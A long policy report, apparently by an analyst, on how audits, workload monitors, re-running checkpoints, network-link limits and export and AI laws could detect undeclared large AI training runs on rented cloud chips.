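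An alarm from this monitor means only that the work was undeclared, since the monitor reacts to a harmless simulation as strongly as to a secret training run. It also needs recordings of every permitted kind of work. When Kimpson left out recordings of the stage of serving in which the model reads a user's prompt, the monitor flagged all work from that stage. A monitor trained on only a few minutes of serving from one day wrongly flagged 29% of the same work on other days.

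This makes the approach better suited to a fleet of chips that serves one model for months than to an ordinary cloud customer that starts new programs every day. False alarms are also a problem at scale. In Kimpson's test, which used one GPU and a very small model, the monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 10,000 GPUs would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day, so an overseer would have to combine readings across machines.

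### Re-running part of a declared job

A stronger check is to re-run some of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust, as Scher and Thiergart propose. One way to do it would be:

1. During the job, the customer saves a checkpoint every hour and immediately gives the inspector its hash, so that it can't substitute another checkpoint later.
2. The inspector chooses some of those hours at random after the job ends.
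3. The customer sends the checkpoint, code and data for each chosen hour to a cluster that both sides trust.
4. The trusted cluster repeats the hour's work, and the inspector compares the result with the next checkpoint.

The results may differ slightly, because chips can add numbers in a different order and round them differently. The inspector therefore needs an agreed tolerance, which should be small enough that the results of a different job would fall outside it.

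If 10% of the hours in the declaration were false, a random sample of 30 hours would include at least one false hour about 96% of the time. If only 1% were false, the chance would fall to 26%. Each hour of a 38,000-chip run would take 38 hours to repeat on 1,000 similar chips, so repeating all 30 sampled hours would take about 48 days. Hourly checkpoints of 10 terabytes each would take up about 22,000 terabytes of storage over a 90-day run.

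The provider would have to keep allocation records precise enough to tie each hour of declared work to particular chips. It might also have to store the checkpoints and supply the hardware and software details that the trusted cluster would need to reproduce them. Re-running a serving job would require keeping users' prompts, which raises privacy problems.

Re-running the declared work confirms that it is genuine but doesn't rule out other work on the same chips. A power meter may also miss this other work. Kimpson and colleagues measured how much energy different calculations use on Nvidia A100s and calculated that a meter, even with the declared number format confirmed, could miss hidden work equal to as much as 1.16 times the machine's capacity in that format. The figure can exceed 1 because the hidden work might use a faster format. Re-running the declared work to measure its energy use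 would reduce the limit to about 0.34, but only if the inspector also knew the clock speed of the original chips. Otherwise, the limit would stay near 1, and the researchers found no deployable way for an inspector to verify the clock speed.

Re-running uses ordinary calculations, so the main obstacle is still the trusted cluster. A domestic regulator might set one up more easily than two rival governments could, since it could use legal powers and its own secure site.

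### Limiting the network links of groups of chips

Scher and Thiergart consider another method especially promising because it requires no access to code. The operator divides its chips into groups with fast connections inside each group and very slow connections to everything else. In their example, a group has 128 chips, and its outside link can carry the text that users send and receive but not the updates that a large training run must exchange.

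If each group's outside link carries 100 million bits per second, a group generating 100,000 tokens a second uses only about 3% of that capacity to send the text. Sending one 2-terabyte set of updates for a trillion-weight model would take 44 hours, whereas ordinary training sends one every few seconds. Working alone at 34% utilisation, 128 H100s would need more than seven years to perform 10^25 operations.

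Training methods that exchange updates less often make the limit less effective. In the earlier example, distant sites that combined their changes every 500 steps needed about 3 billion bits per second. That is still 30 times what this link can carry, but a smaller model or better compression would reduce the requirement. The limited groups could also generate practice solutions for a reinforcement learning run elsewhere, because that text passes through the link as easily as answers to users.

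The limit would inconvenience honest customers too. Loading a new trillion-weight model through the slow link would also take 44 hours, so the operator would need a faster route that inspectors could supervise. Services that produce video would need more bandwidth than text services, and customers couldn't use the groups for large training jobs.

The provider would have to rearrange its network, enforce the link-speed limit in its switches and let inspectors look for extra cables. Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that minor changes to existing technology would probably be enough, which makes the method closer to practical use than most of the others they reviewed. Auditors could also use familiar tests, treating the approved link speed as a configuration baseline and checking that any increase triggered an alert and had a matching change ticket.

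## How far the auditor's word can be relied on

Every check described so far depends on an auditor who will look for evidence unfavorable to the client and report it. Suppose a provider says that 400 nodes sent no telemetry for a month because they were under repair. Checking that would take two more days, and the answer might embarrass the client. If the auditor accepts the explanation without checking it, a reader of the final report will probably never know that it wasn't verified.

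### The provider as client

The provider usually chooses and pays the auditor, sets the boundary of the audit and controls who reads the full report. An auditor who gives an unfavourable opinion could lose next year's contract to a more lenient competitor. This pressure can weaken an audit without anyone lying. An auditor on a low fee may interview fewer people, take the provider's word more often and choose the easiest records to test.

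The accounting profession has several safeguards against unreliable audits. Its standards require auditors to be competent, objective and independent. In peer review, outside accountants examine some of a firm's finished audits and can require it to change its methods. Clients can also complain to a state board of accountancy, which regulates the profession. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*, an accountant can be liable for false claims that others make on the accountant's behalf. A large audit firm also has many other clients, so a scandal could cost it far more than one provider's fee.

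Customers who read reports closely also discourage weak audits, because a provider wastes its money on a report that business customers reject. This works for security because a bank that stores data with a cloud provider suffers if the provider's controls fail. But the bank loses nothing if another customer trains a large model without declaring it, and some developers may prefer a provider that asks few questions. The government has the strongest reason to read a report on compute rules critically, but it is not the auditor's client.

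### The Gujarat experiment

Some of the best evidence on these incentives comes from pollution audits in India. Since 1996, highly polluting factories in the state of Gujarat have had to hire an auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. As safeguards, audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its certificate for a false report. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while properly measuring a typical textile plant's pollution cost about 40,000. Many auditors were apparently not taking all the measurements.

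Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement on 473 plants. For two years, 233 of them, chosen at random, came under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
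- In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely their readings matched the engineers'.

The other 240 plants continued to hire their own auditors. Towards the end of the experiment, engineers made unannounced visits to a sample of plants in both groups to compare the auditors' accuracy.

Under the old rules, the auditors' figures were badly wrong. They reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit for soot and dust, but the engineers found 59% above it. Of the auditors' soot and dust readings, 73% fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, while the engineers found only 19% of plants in that range. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

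The new rules reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked in both groups at the same time, and they reported more violations at plants assigned to them than at plants that had hired them. Better auditors joining the scheme therefore can't fully explain the improvement.

Pollution also fell, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). Capping the most extreme 1% of readings reduces that figure to 0.11, because the average depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old rules. Nearly all the improvement came from the worst polluters. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be chance. The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern, since a plant slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest auditor. The regulator threatened closure or ordered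 the power cut off in over 70% of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit.

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they could not measure the effect of each one. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that the pay helped, but the researchers did not randomise when it began.

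### What carries over to cloud audits

In Gujarat, a second team could check an auditor's reading by measuring the same chimney, but a SOC 2 opinion that controls worked "in all material respects" contains no number to check. A compute regulator could solve this by also asking auditors for figures, such as how many customers exceeded 50,000 chip-days or how many emergency quota increases stayed in place past their expiry dates. A second team could then recalculate those figures to measure the auditor's accuracy.

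Two teams recalculating a total from the same provider's records could agree on a false result. Some of the repeat checks should therefore be physical, such as counting the accelerators in a room or measuring the power to a few racks.

There are also far fewer companies to audit. With hundreds of factories, repeating a fifth of the readings was enough to make every auditor cautious. Five companies own most of the world's AI computing power. If a regulator re-checked one of their five audits each year, each provider's audit would go unchecked in most years. The regulator would do better to repeat a fifth of the tests in every audit.

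Random assignment would be harder too, because few audit firms are likely to understand accelerator clusters, and each would need time to learn a provider's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where getting to know a client is expensive. A compute regulator might assign firms for three years and stagger the changes so that the providers don't all get new auditors at once.

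The 80% figure does not carry over to audits of cloud providers. Gujarat's audit market was so poor that plants could reportedly buy a report for as little as 10,000 rupees, and a large accounting firm with a reputation to protect may report far fewer false findings in the first place. Duflo and colleagues accept that a concentrated market can encourage better audits, but they doubt that reputation is enough without oversight, given the recent history of US financial auditing. The lesson about penalties does seem to apply. If an undeclared training run carried no serious penalty, a more honest audit would give providers and developers little reason to change their behavior.

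### Identical SOC 2 reports

Price pressure affects cloud audits too. Dozens of software companies now sell tools that automatically collect evidence for SOC 2 audits. Some promise results within weeks or even hours and refer their customers to accounting firms, often small ones. Terry O'Brien, a director at the audit firm Schellman, told Journal of Accountancy that "any five of their reports" would be the same apart from the client's logo. Schellman competes with these firms, so O'Brien has an interest in criticising them. The software companies say their tools make audits cheaper and more efficient, and critics in the profession agree that automatic evidence collection is useful.

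In May 2026, the AICPA issued an alert about firms whose audits have identical reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests from one client to the next, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*. Such audits do not meet professional standards, because an auditor is supposed to design the tests around each client's risks.

The alert also shows a gap in peer review. A reviewer who reads one templated report may find nothing wrong, because the template describes a reasonable audit. The problem becomes obvious only when the reviewer sees the same tests and sample sizes in reports on, say, a payroll company and a GPU cloud. AICPA now advises reviewers who see warning signs to compare several audits from the same firm, often about five. It also planned to contact lead reviewers early in the process, starting in June 2026, and it has experts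 check some of the reviewers' work.

IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) reports that an anonymous whistleblower accused Delve, a compliance software startup, of fabricating SOC 2 and ISO 27001 evidence and using audit firms that approved reports without proper testing. Delve denies supplying fake evidence. In a response quoted by AIChief, it says that it provides draft templates, as its competitors do, and that customers can choose their own auditor. An anonymous accusation is weak evidence, and AICPA's warning is a better reason to worry about templated audits.

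These cases involve quick, cheap audits, so the risk is probably greater at small GPU clouds than at the largest providers. An overseer could ask a small provider's audit firm for several of its other reports, with client names removed, and look for tests that never mention accelerators.

### An approval despite missing information

An auditor may be unable to make the largest providers hand over information. ProPublica, a US investigative news organisation, found an example in FedRAMP's review of GCC High, a set of Microsoft cloud services for sensitive government data.

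In 2020, FedRAMP's reviewers asked Microsoft for diagrams showing where GCC High, its cloud service for government, encrypted data moving between servers. Three years later, after 480 hours of review and 18 technical meetings, they still did not have the detail they wanted, and FedRAMP ended the review. A new team restarted it in 2024, finished reviewing only two of the many services, and reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP still authorised GCC High that December, with conditions and a warning about unknown risks, largely because government agencies were already using it.

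Microsoft hired two outside assessors, first Coalfire and then Kratos. According to a former FedRAMP reviewer, both privately admitted they could not get enough information from Microsoft for a proper assessment. FedRAMP had encouraged assessors to share such concerns confidentially, knowing assessors might not want to put them in a report for a paying client. FedRAMP later placed Kratos under a corrective action plan, which can lead to a loss of accreditation.

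Kratos and Microsoft dispute much of this. Kratos stands by its recommendation of GCC High and says Microsoft supplied all the required diagrams. It denies that it would approve a product it could not fully examine. Coalfire did not answer ProPublica's questions. Microsoft told ProPublica that it had provided comprehensive documentation and that FedRAMP had no standard for the diagrams. In a separate statement, Microsoft called recent reporting "flawed" and pointed to GCC High's annual audits and continuous monitoring.

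ProPublica relied partly on unnamed former staff, but it also reviewed internal memos, emails and meeting minutes. Its findings suggest that an assessor can formally recommend a service while keeping serious doubts private, though they don't establish that GCC High was insecure. If the same happened in a compute audit, a regulator might read that the provider's controls worked without learning that the auditor had never seen the scheduler logs.

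### What the security plan left out

An auditor can also miss something because nobody mentions it. In July 2025, ProPublica reported that Microsoft had used engineers in China for about a decade to help maintain US Defense Department systems. American "digital escorts" with security clearances supervised the engineers but often lacked the technical skill to judge their work. The copy of Microsoft's security plan that ProPublica obtained did not mention foreign engineers or operations in China.

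Microsoft defended the arrangement, saying that it was tightly monitored and had been disclosed to the government. ProPublica reported that the company declined to comment on the omissions from its security plans and had stopped using China-based engineers for Defense Department work. The department has since banned the practice. It also requires companies to keep a digital record of maintenance by their other foreign engineers, according to ProPublica.

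An assessor who tested only what the plan described would have had no reason to ask about the escorts. A compute auditor could similarly miss a cluster that the provider left out of the system description. Auditors could also lack the skills they need, as the escorts did. If an auditor watches a provider's engineer search the scheduler logs but can't tell whether the search excludes internal accounts, the auditor is verifying little.

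A provider's employees may also deliberately mislead the auditor. In December 2025, the US Justice Department announced the indictment of a former Accenture employee for allegedly misleading agencies about the security of the company's cloud platform. Prosecutors allege that she hid problems from outside assessors and told colleagues to conceal the system's true state during demonstrations. She has pleaded not guilty. Prosecutors have not charged Accenture, which says it alerted the government to the matter.

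### Paying and equipping auditors differently

A government could copy Gujarat's payment system by charging each provider a fee based on its number of accelerators and using the money to pay auditors whom the government assigns. The provider could no longer dismiss an auditor for an unwelcome finding. The government would also have to stop audit firms from selling other services to the provider, because they might be lenient to win that work.

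But changing who pays the auditor would not have produced Microsoft's missing diagrams. It would also make the audit depend more on the regulator, which can be weak. When ProPublica investigated FedRAMP, it had about two dozen employees and an annual budget of $10 million, and had already struggled to reject a product that agencies relied on. A compute regulator should settle what evidence it needs before a cluster opens, while it can still realistically refuse.

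**Access to raw logs.** Auditors would be harder to mislead, especially with staged demonstrations, if they could search the original records themselves. The provider could set up a secure room at its site with a read-only copy of its allocation, quota and switch logs. The auditor would write the searches and take away only the results. To check that the copy was genuine, the auditor could compare its hashes with those the provider had sent each month.

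Unannounced tests would make it harder for a provider to hide problems before an audit. Gujarat's ordinary auditors arranged their visits in advance, which gave plants time to switch on pollution controls. A cloud provider with two weeks' notice could similarly restore missing alerts, change labels or reconnect monitoring agents, but it could do far less with an hour's notice. The auditor could choose 20 racks on arrival, compare their serial numbers with the inventory and ask which customer the scheduler lists for each. The provider would need to agree in advance on safety rules and escorts, because an inspector who unplugs the wrong cable could stop a customer's job.

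Secret test customers are another option. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical proposal in which a supervisor secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. A compute regulator could open two small accounts through companies with the same owner and check whether the provider's customer register links them. If it doesn't, the regulator could see whether the auditor notices. This would cost little, since each account would need only a few GPUs.

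An accounting licence does not show that an auditor can tell an accelerator's busy time from its utilisation. A regulator could give prospective auditors a month of invented logs containing planted errors, such as a missing cluster, a mislabelled account and a run in the wrong number format. Firms that missed too many would have to hire engineers or work with a technical partner before they could audit a large provider.

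FedRAMP's confidential channel depended on assessors choosing to criticise a client. A legal duty to report would remove that choice. It could require auditors to tell the regulator within a few days if a provider withheld logs, could not explain a large gap in its records or appeared to have hidden a training run. The General Services Administration, which runs FedRAMP, told ProPublica that assessors should record such problems formally so that the provider can fix them. That is fairer to a provider that has made an honest mistake, but if the auditor suspects concealment, telling the provider first could give it time to change the evidence.

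A duty to report might make staff less open with auditors, so the law would need to define these cases narrowly. The law should probably also require providers to tell the regulator when they replace their auditor. The change may be innocent, but the regulator could ask the departing firm whether it had been able to finish its work.

Access to raw logs and a duty to report look like the best start for a government that could make only two of these changes. These two address the failures in the GCC High case most directly and don't require a new system for assigning auditors. Repeat checks should come next, because Duflo and colleagues argue that auditors may simply keep higher fees unless someone checks their work.

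### Different levels of assurance

A regulator may not need the same certainty about every provider. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes AI Assurance Levels for audits of leading AI developers, to show readers how much confidence an audit supports. It also calls for deep and secure access to information, continuous assurance, and independent auditors with relevant expertise. It discusses alternatives to having the audited company pay for the audit.

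A similar scale for cloud providers might apply to one claim, that no customer used the provider's chips for an undeclared run of more than 10^25 operations.

| Level | What the auditor does | What a reader can conclude |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Interviews staff and reads the provider's procedures | The provider has a plan for detecting large runs |
| 2 | Recalculates customers' totals from a year of allocation records | The plan worked, provided the records are accurate |
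| 3 | Compares raw logs with purchases, invoices and electricity use, and makes unannounced visits | Hiding a large run would have required several sets of false records |
| 4 | Assumes the provider may be lying, and uses independent meters and trusted hardware to check its claims | A large run is unlikely even if the provider tried to conceal it |

Auditors could do most of the work for the first three levels now if they had enough access. The fourth depends partly on hardware still in development. A domestic regulator might accept level 2 for a medium-sized provider and require level 3 for the largest. Rival governments checking compliance with a treaty would want level 4, because each might suspect the other of helping its own companies to cheat.

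A single company-wide grade can mislead, because a provider might reach level 3 at its main site and only level 1 at a new one. The auditor should therefore give a level for each claim at each site. A provider might also advertise a level 1 audit as a full inspection, much as some companies treat any SOC 2 report as proof of security.

### The costs of stronger audits

Customers have good reason to worry about auditors reading their usage records. Daily chip counts could show when a developer started a large training run, and a competitor could use them to guess when the next model would appear. The audit firm might also work for that competitor.

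The provider could reduce this risk by replacing customers' names with codes in the logs. But an auditor who saw only codes could not check whether several accounts belonged to one owner. A separate small team could check the ownership register without seeing how much computing anyone used. The regulator would keep the key that links the two sets of findings and use it only when a total crossed the threshold.

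Collecting more records also creates new targets for attackers. If an audit firm stored logs from five large providers, a single break-in could reveal where the biggest models were training and which staff controlled the machines. Keeping the logs at each provider's site avoids a central archive. The auditor's account should be read-only, sit outside the network that controls the cluster, and expire when the audit ends. The provider could still watch what the auditor searched for and guess which customers were under suspicion, so the auditor should mix in some random searches.

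Small providers would spend a larger share of their revenue on audits. If an audit costs at least $300,000 and each accelerator earns $2 an hour all year, a provider with 1,000 accelerators would take in about $17.5 million and spend at least 1.7% of it on the audit. A provider with 100,000 would take in about $1.75 billion, so even an audit costing ten times as much would take less than 0.2% of its revenue. Applying the same strict rules to every provider could therefore push customers towards the largest companies.

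A regulator could exempt small providers from the full audit. At 10^15 operations per second each, about 317 chips would have to run at full speed for a year to reach the threshold of 10^25 operations, or about half as many if they train in FP8. A provider with 100 H100s could file an annual chip count instead. It should still record who its customers are, because a developer could rent from 30 exempt providers of that size and reach the threshold in about 39 days at full speed.

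## What current law asks of providers and where audits fit

An auditor needs a rule or standard to audit against. The alerts and registers of training runs described above depend on a law that requires cloud providers to look for undeclared runs, and neither the United States nor the European Union appears to have one. The closest is a US export rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. It depends on who a data centre's customers are and how much capacity they hold, both of which an auditor can test. Most other AI laws apply to the companies that develop models.

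### The US rule on remote access

US export controls on advanced chips previously did not cover renting time on them. Wiley Rein's law firm alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this gap to January 2009, when BIS advised that supplying computing capacity through the cloud fell outside its regulations. BIS repeated that view in 2014.

A Chinese company that could not import an H100 could therefore rent one abroad. Buying one through a foreign subsidiary was harder, because such subsidiaries need a licence wherever they operate, as guidance from May 2026 confirmed (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026). But the subsidiary could still rent from another company's data centre. IFP estimates that China could have remote access to the equivalent of about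 one million H100s by the end of 2026 (range 680,000 to 1.46 million), according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026).

The new rule, 15 C.F.R. § 744.24, requires anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers covered chips to have a licence if they have "knowledge" that a data centre anywhere in the world will use the chips to provide more than 12,000,000 TPP, or about 760 H100s, to certain companies. These are companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a "Country Group D:5" country. D:5 is the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China.

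Under US export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer that awareness from a person's deliberate avoidance of the facts. A provider therefore can't protect itself by never asking who owns a customer.

The 12,000,000 TPP limit applies to a single data centre or to several linked ones. Whether it also applies to the combined capacity of separate customers is less clear. Morrison Foerster describes the limit as applying to capacity provided to "companies" from the listed countries, while Wiley Rein refers to "an entity". If two unrelated Chinese-owned customers each rent 400 H100s in one building, their combined capacity of about 12.7 million TPP exceeds the limit, but each customer's share does not. An auditor would have to settle which reading applies before testing anything. BIS is taking comments on the rule until 19 January 2027, and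 Morrison Foerster recommends that companies raise the question of how to add up capacity.

The rule also applies to changes of use after export. Suppose a data centre in Norway rents 500 H100s to a company whose ultimate parent is in Beijing. Those chips total 7.9 million TPP, so the provider needs no licence. The customer then asks for 400 more, which would bring the total to 14.2 million. The provider now needs a licence before it reallocates the additional chips, even if it bought them from a reseller years earlier and never dealt with the original exporter.

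Smaller changes can matter too. If a customer with 740 H100s loses 40 of them to a fault and an engineer raises the customer's quota by 40 at 2 a.m., the account holds 780, or about 12.3 million TPP, until the broken chips are removed from its total. Whether broken chips count towards the limit is another question for BIS, but a careful provider would require a compliance check on any emergency increase for a customer this close to the limit.

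Providers that already served such customers above the limit before the rule was published have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Without one by then, they must stop the service or "face future export restrictions". They need to start counting before February because BIS needs time to decide on each application.

An exemption covers qualifying commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers or posts for social media users, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Extends Advanced Computing Controls to Data Centers Worldwide* (2026). The customer's type of work therefore matters legally, and a customer that trains language models has a reason to describe them as something else.

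A separate part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, regardless of who the data centre's customers are. Qualifying US-headquartered companies are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction. Those reports could give BIS an independent list of chips to compare with a provider's inventory.

### Due diligence without an auditor

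The rule requires data centres, foreign chip factories and chip exporters to carry out "robust due diligence on their customers" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). This includes looking for direct or indirect ownership or control by people in the listed countries. The rule does not appear to require an independent auditor to check the provider's investigation.

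US export regulations separately require companies to keep records of covered transactions for five years. This clearly includes contracts, invoices and shipping documents. It's less clear whether it includes a scheduler's allocation logs, which are the best evidence of how much capacity a customer held on a given day. BIS could remove the doubt by naming allocation and quota logs in the final rule.

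Tracing owners can be difficult even for a diligent provider. Parker Poe's *New Affiliates Rule Expands Export Control Risks* (2026) discusses a different US rule, which restricts affiliates of blacklisted companies. The law firm found no commercial screening tool that could add up the stakes that companies on several lists hold in one customer. It also warned that EU privacy law and China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law may forbid a company from obtaining the ownership data BIS wants. The test in § 744.24 is simpler because the location of the ultimate parent's headquarters is often public, but a shell company's hidden owner would still be hard to trace.

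BIS has elsewhere used independent checks instead of letting sellers certify their own chips. Under its January 2026 rule on chip exports to China, the US laboratory that tests a chip's performance must meet conflict-of-interest requirements and cannot be controlled by a company based in a D:5 country or Macau, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The rule also covers the receiving company's procedures for identifying customers and blocking unauthorised remote access.

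### What an audit could establish under the rule

A provider could voluntarily hire an auditor to check its compliance with § 744.24. Most of the tests would be those described in earlier sections, applied to new questions.

| Question | Records an auditor could test | What could remain uncertain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Where is the customer's ultimate parent? | Customer register, company registries, payments | Hidden owners, and resellers' own customers |
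| How much capacity did covered customers hold? | Equipment inventory, allocation logs, quotas | How the rule adds customers together |
| Are two sites linked? | Network plans, switch logs, configuration records | Whether they work as "a unified whole" in the legal sense |
| Did the use change after export? | Quota changes and reallocations, traced from logs to tickets | Changes that never reached a log |
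| Is the work an exempt recommender system? | Contract, customer declaration, workload readings | Other work on the same chips |
| Did the provider have "knowledge"? | Due diligence files and the dates staff saw warning signs | What those staff believed |

Capacity is the easiest of these to establish, because utilisation doesn't matter. An auditor who has checked the inventory and quotas can calculate the largest TPP each customer held during the year and when they held it.

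Ownership information is weaker evidence because much of it comes from the customer. The phrase "to or for" in the rule makes checking harder still, because it also covers services that a customer buys on someone else's behalf. A company in Dubai might rent 2,000 H100s and run jobs on them for a client in Shanghai. The provider's records would correctly show a customer in Dubai, and only the Dubai company's contracts would show who benefited.

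An auditor shouldn't give an opinion on "knowledge". The files can show that a compliance officer received a warning on 3 March and approved the account on 5 March, but investigators and courts should decide what that officer knew.

Full compliance with § 744.24 would not show whether anyone had trained a large model, because the rule limits capacity, not operations. It also does not cover American developers, which train most of the largest models. Anyone overseeing training runs could still reuse the inventory, customer register and allocation logs that a provider assembles for BIS.

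### Earlier plans to identify cloud customers

Several earlier proposals came closer to covering training runs directly. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed that US providers identify customers above a compute threshold, keep records on them and report high-risk ones to the government. They wanted a threshold that was high enough to exempt ordinary customers and could be revised as models grew. No government has adopted the full scheme.

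The US Commerce Department proposed a related rule in January 2024. It would have required American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers, make foreign resellers do the same and certify their procedures every year. Providers would also have had to report any foreign customer that trained a large model capable of assisting cyberattacks. The proposal did not cover domestic customers. Commerce took comments but appears never to have issued a final rule.

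Part of that proposal relied on Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which set the two compute thresholds discussed earlier. The order required developers above the training threshold to report their plans and safety tests to the government, and owners of very large clusters to report the clusters' location and capacity. In September 2024, BIS proposed a rule to make this reporting quarterly. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before BIS had finished the rule.

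California's legislature passed a bill with a similar duty, SB 1047, but the governor vetoed it in September 2024. The bill would have required operators of large clusters to identify any customer renting enough capacity to train a covered model, assess whether the customer intended to train one, and keep records for the state's attorney general. It would also have required developers to hire independent auditors every year. Its successor, SB 53, dropped the duties on cluster operators.

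A BIS programme created in 2024 offered providers an incentive instead of threatening a penalty. A data centre abroad could become a "validated end user" and receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that, in return, operators might have to provide detailed information about their customers, security and compliance procedures. The host country also had to give assurances about the technology's safety.

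The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (the Diffusion Rule) of January 2025 expanded this into a worldwide system. According to *New BIS License Types*, a company with "universal" status could build data centres in most countries under a single authorisation, but it had to keep its computing power within geographic limits, such as placing no more than 7% of its total in any one country outside a group of close allies. An auditor could check that figure from chip inventories alone, without information about customers' jobs.

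The system never operated as planned. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, and the November 2026 rule formally removed most of it. The validated programme predates the Diffusion Rule, so it may survive in its 2024 form. It is the most useful precedent here for BIS because it gives operators that want faster chip deliveries a reason to open their records.

### Laws aimed at developers

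The EU AI Act applies to the "provider" of a general-purpose model, the company that develops it and puts it on the market. A cloud company that only rents out the chips is not a provider under the Act. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model's training compute exceeding 10^25 floating-point operations, or of learning that it will. It must also document the computing used in training.

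The Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models let developers estimate that computing either from the model's size and training data or by the measured method described earlier. The estimate should be accurate to within 30%. A developer that rented chips could support its figure with the cloud provider's invoices and telemetry, but it is free to choose either method. The Commission can demand documents from the developer and evaluate its model, but the Act gives the Commission no obvious comparable power over the company that hosted the run.

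The Act affects cloud providers indirectly. A developer of a model with systemic risk must protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. If the weights are stored in a rented data centre, the developer will probably want the cloud provider's SOC 2 report. Existing security audits therefore have a role under the Act, though not in counting operations.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million and allows 72 hours for incident reports, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Neither law makes a cloud provider check whether its customers have crossed the threshold.

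Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). These audits cover the developer rather than its cloud provider. The auditor could ask for the developer's copies of cloud invoices and usage reports and compare them with its disclosures. But a developer trying to hide a run could withhold the invoices for it, and the auditor would have no contract with the cloud provider that might expose the omission.

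A company such as Google, which develops models and owns the data centres, already holds the records itself. Illinois could probably get more evidence about training runs from such developers than from those that rent computing capacity, if it interprets the audit broadly enough to include scheduler logs.

All of these laws start from a figure that the developer calculates. Regulators could check that figure much more easily if cloud providers had a small duty, such as confirming on request how many chips a named customer held and on which dates.

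### How financial regulators oversee cloud providers

European financial regulators already have direct powers over cloud companies. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, addresses the risk that a failure at one technology supplier could disrupt many banks. The European supervisory authorities designate some suppliers as "critical", and their first list, in November 2025, had 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle.

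Each critical supplier has a lead overseer, one of the three EU authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets. The overseer can demand documents, examine records, interview staff and inspect premises, including some outside the EU if the company agrees and the local authorities do not object. If a supplier refuses to cooperate, the overseer can fine it up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day it delays, for up to six months. Suppliers pay fees that cover the cost of the oversight.

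Under DORA, banks' contracts for critical services must also give the bank, its auditors and its regulator the right to inspect the supplier. This makes it hard for cloud companies, at least in Europe, to argue that they can't let outsiders examine their systems.

These powers have limits. The overseer issues recommendations, which a supplier may reject if it explains why. As a last resort, national regulators can make banks stop using the service. That threat works because banks are valuable customers. A compute regulator would have no similar group of customers to withdraw, so it would need power over the provider itself, such as through fines or chip licences.

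DORA also covers only risks to the financial sector. An overseer examining a provider's change management might see records of a large quota increase for an AI developer, but could not use DORA to investigate whether the developer had declared its training run. CoreWeave, which hosts some of the largest AI clusters, was not on the first list of critical providers designated under DORA. Regulators would need a separate law for AI, though they could copy much of DORA's oversight framework.

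### Pending bills and proposals

The Remote Access Security Act, which the US House of Representatives has passed, would give BIS explicit authority over remote access to controlled technology. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* explains that the bill would cover foreign persons who reach controlled items through the internet or a cloud service. BIS could then regulate the rental of chips directly, instead of relying on transfers of them. Providers would still need to know who their customers are, but a court challenge to the regulation would be less likely to succeed.

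Other proposals go well beyond export control. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). The government could enforce a pause only if it could find companies that kept training. Cloud records would be one of the main places to look, along with chip sales and electricity use.

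OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a more gradual scheme on 30 November 2026. Under the proposal, reported in The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), AI companies would agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability, and would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The suggested measure is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text.

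Provider records could help show that every large model had been tested, though they can't be used to determine a model's perplexity. If a company submitted two models for testing but its cloud provider's records were consistent with three large runs, the other companies would want an explanation. Without some such check, each company would have to trust its competitors to disclose their best models.

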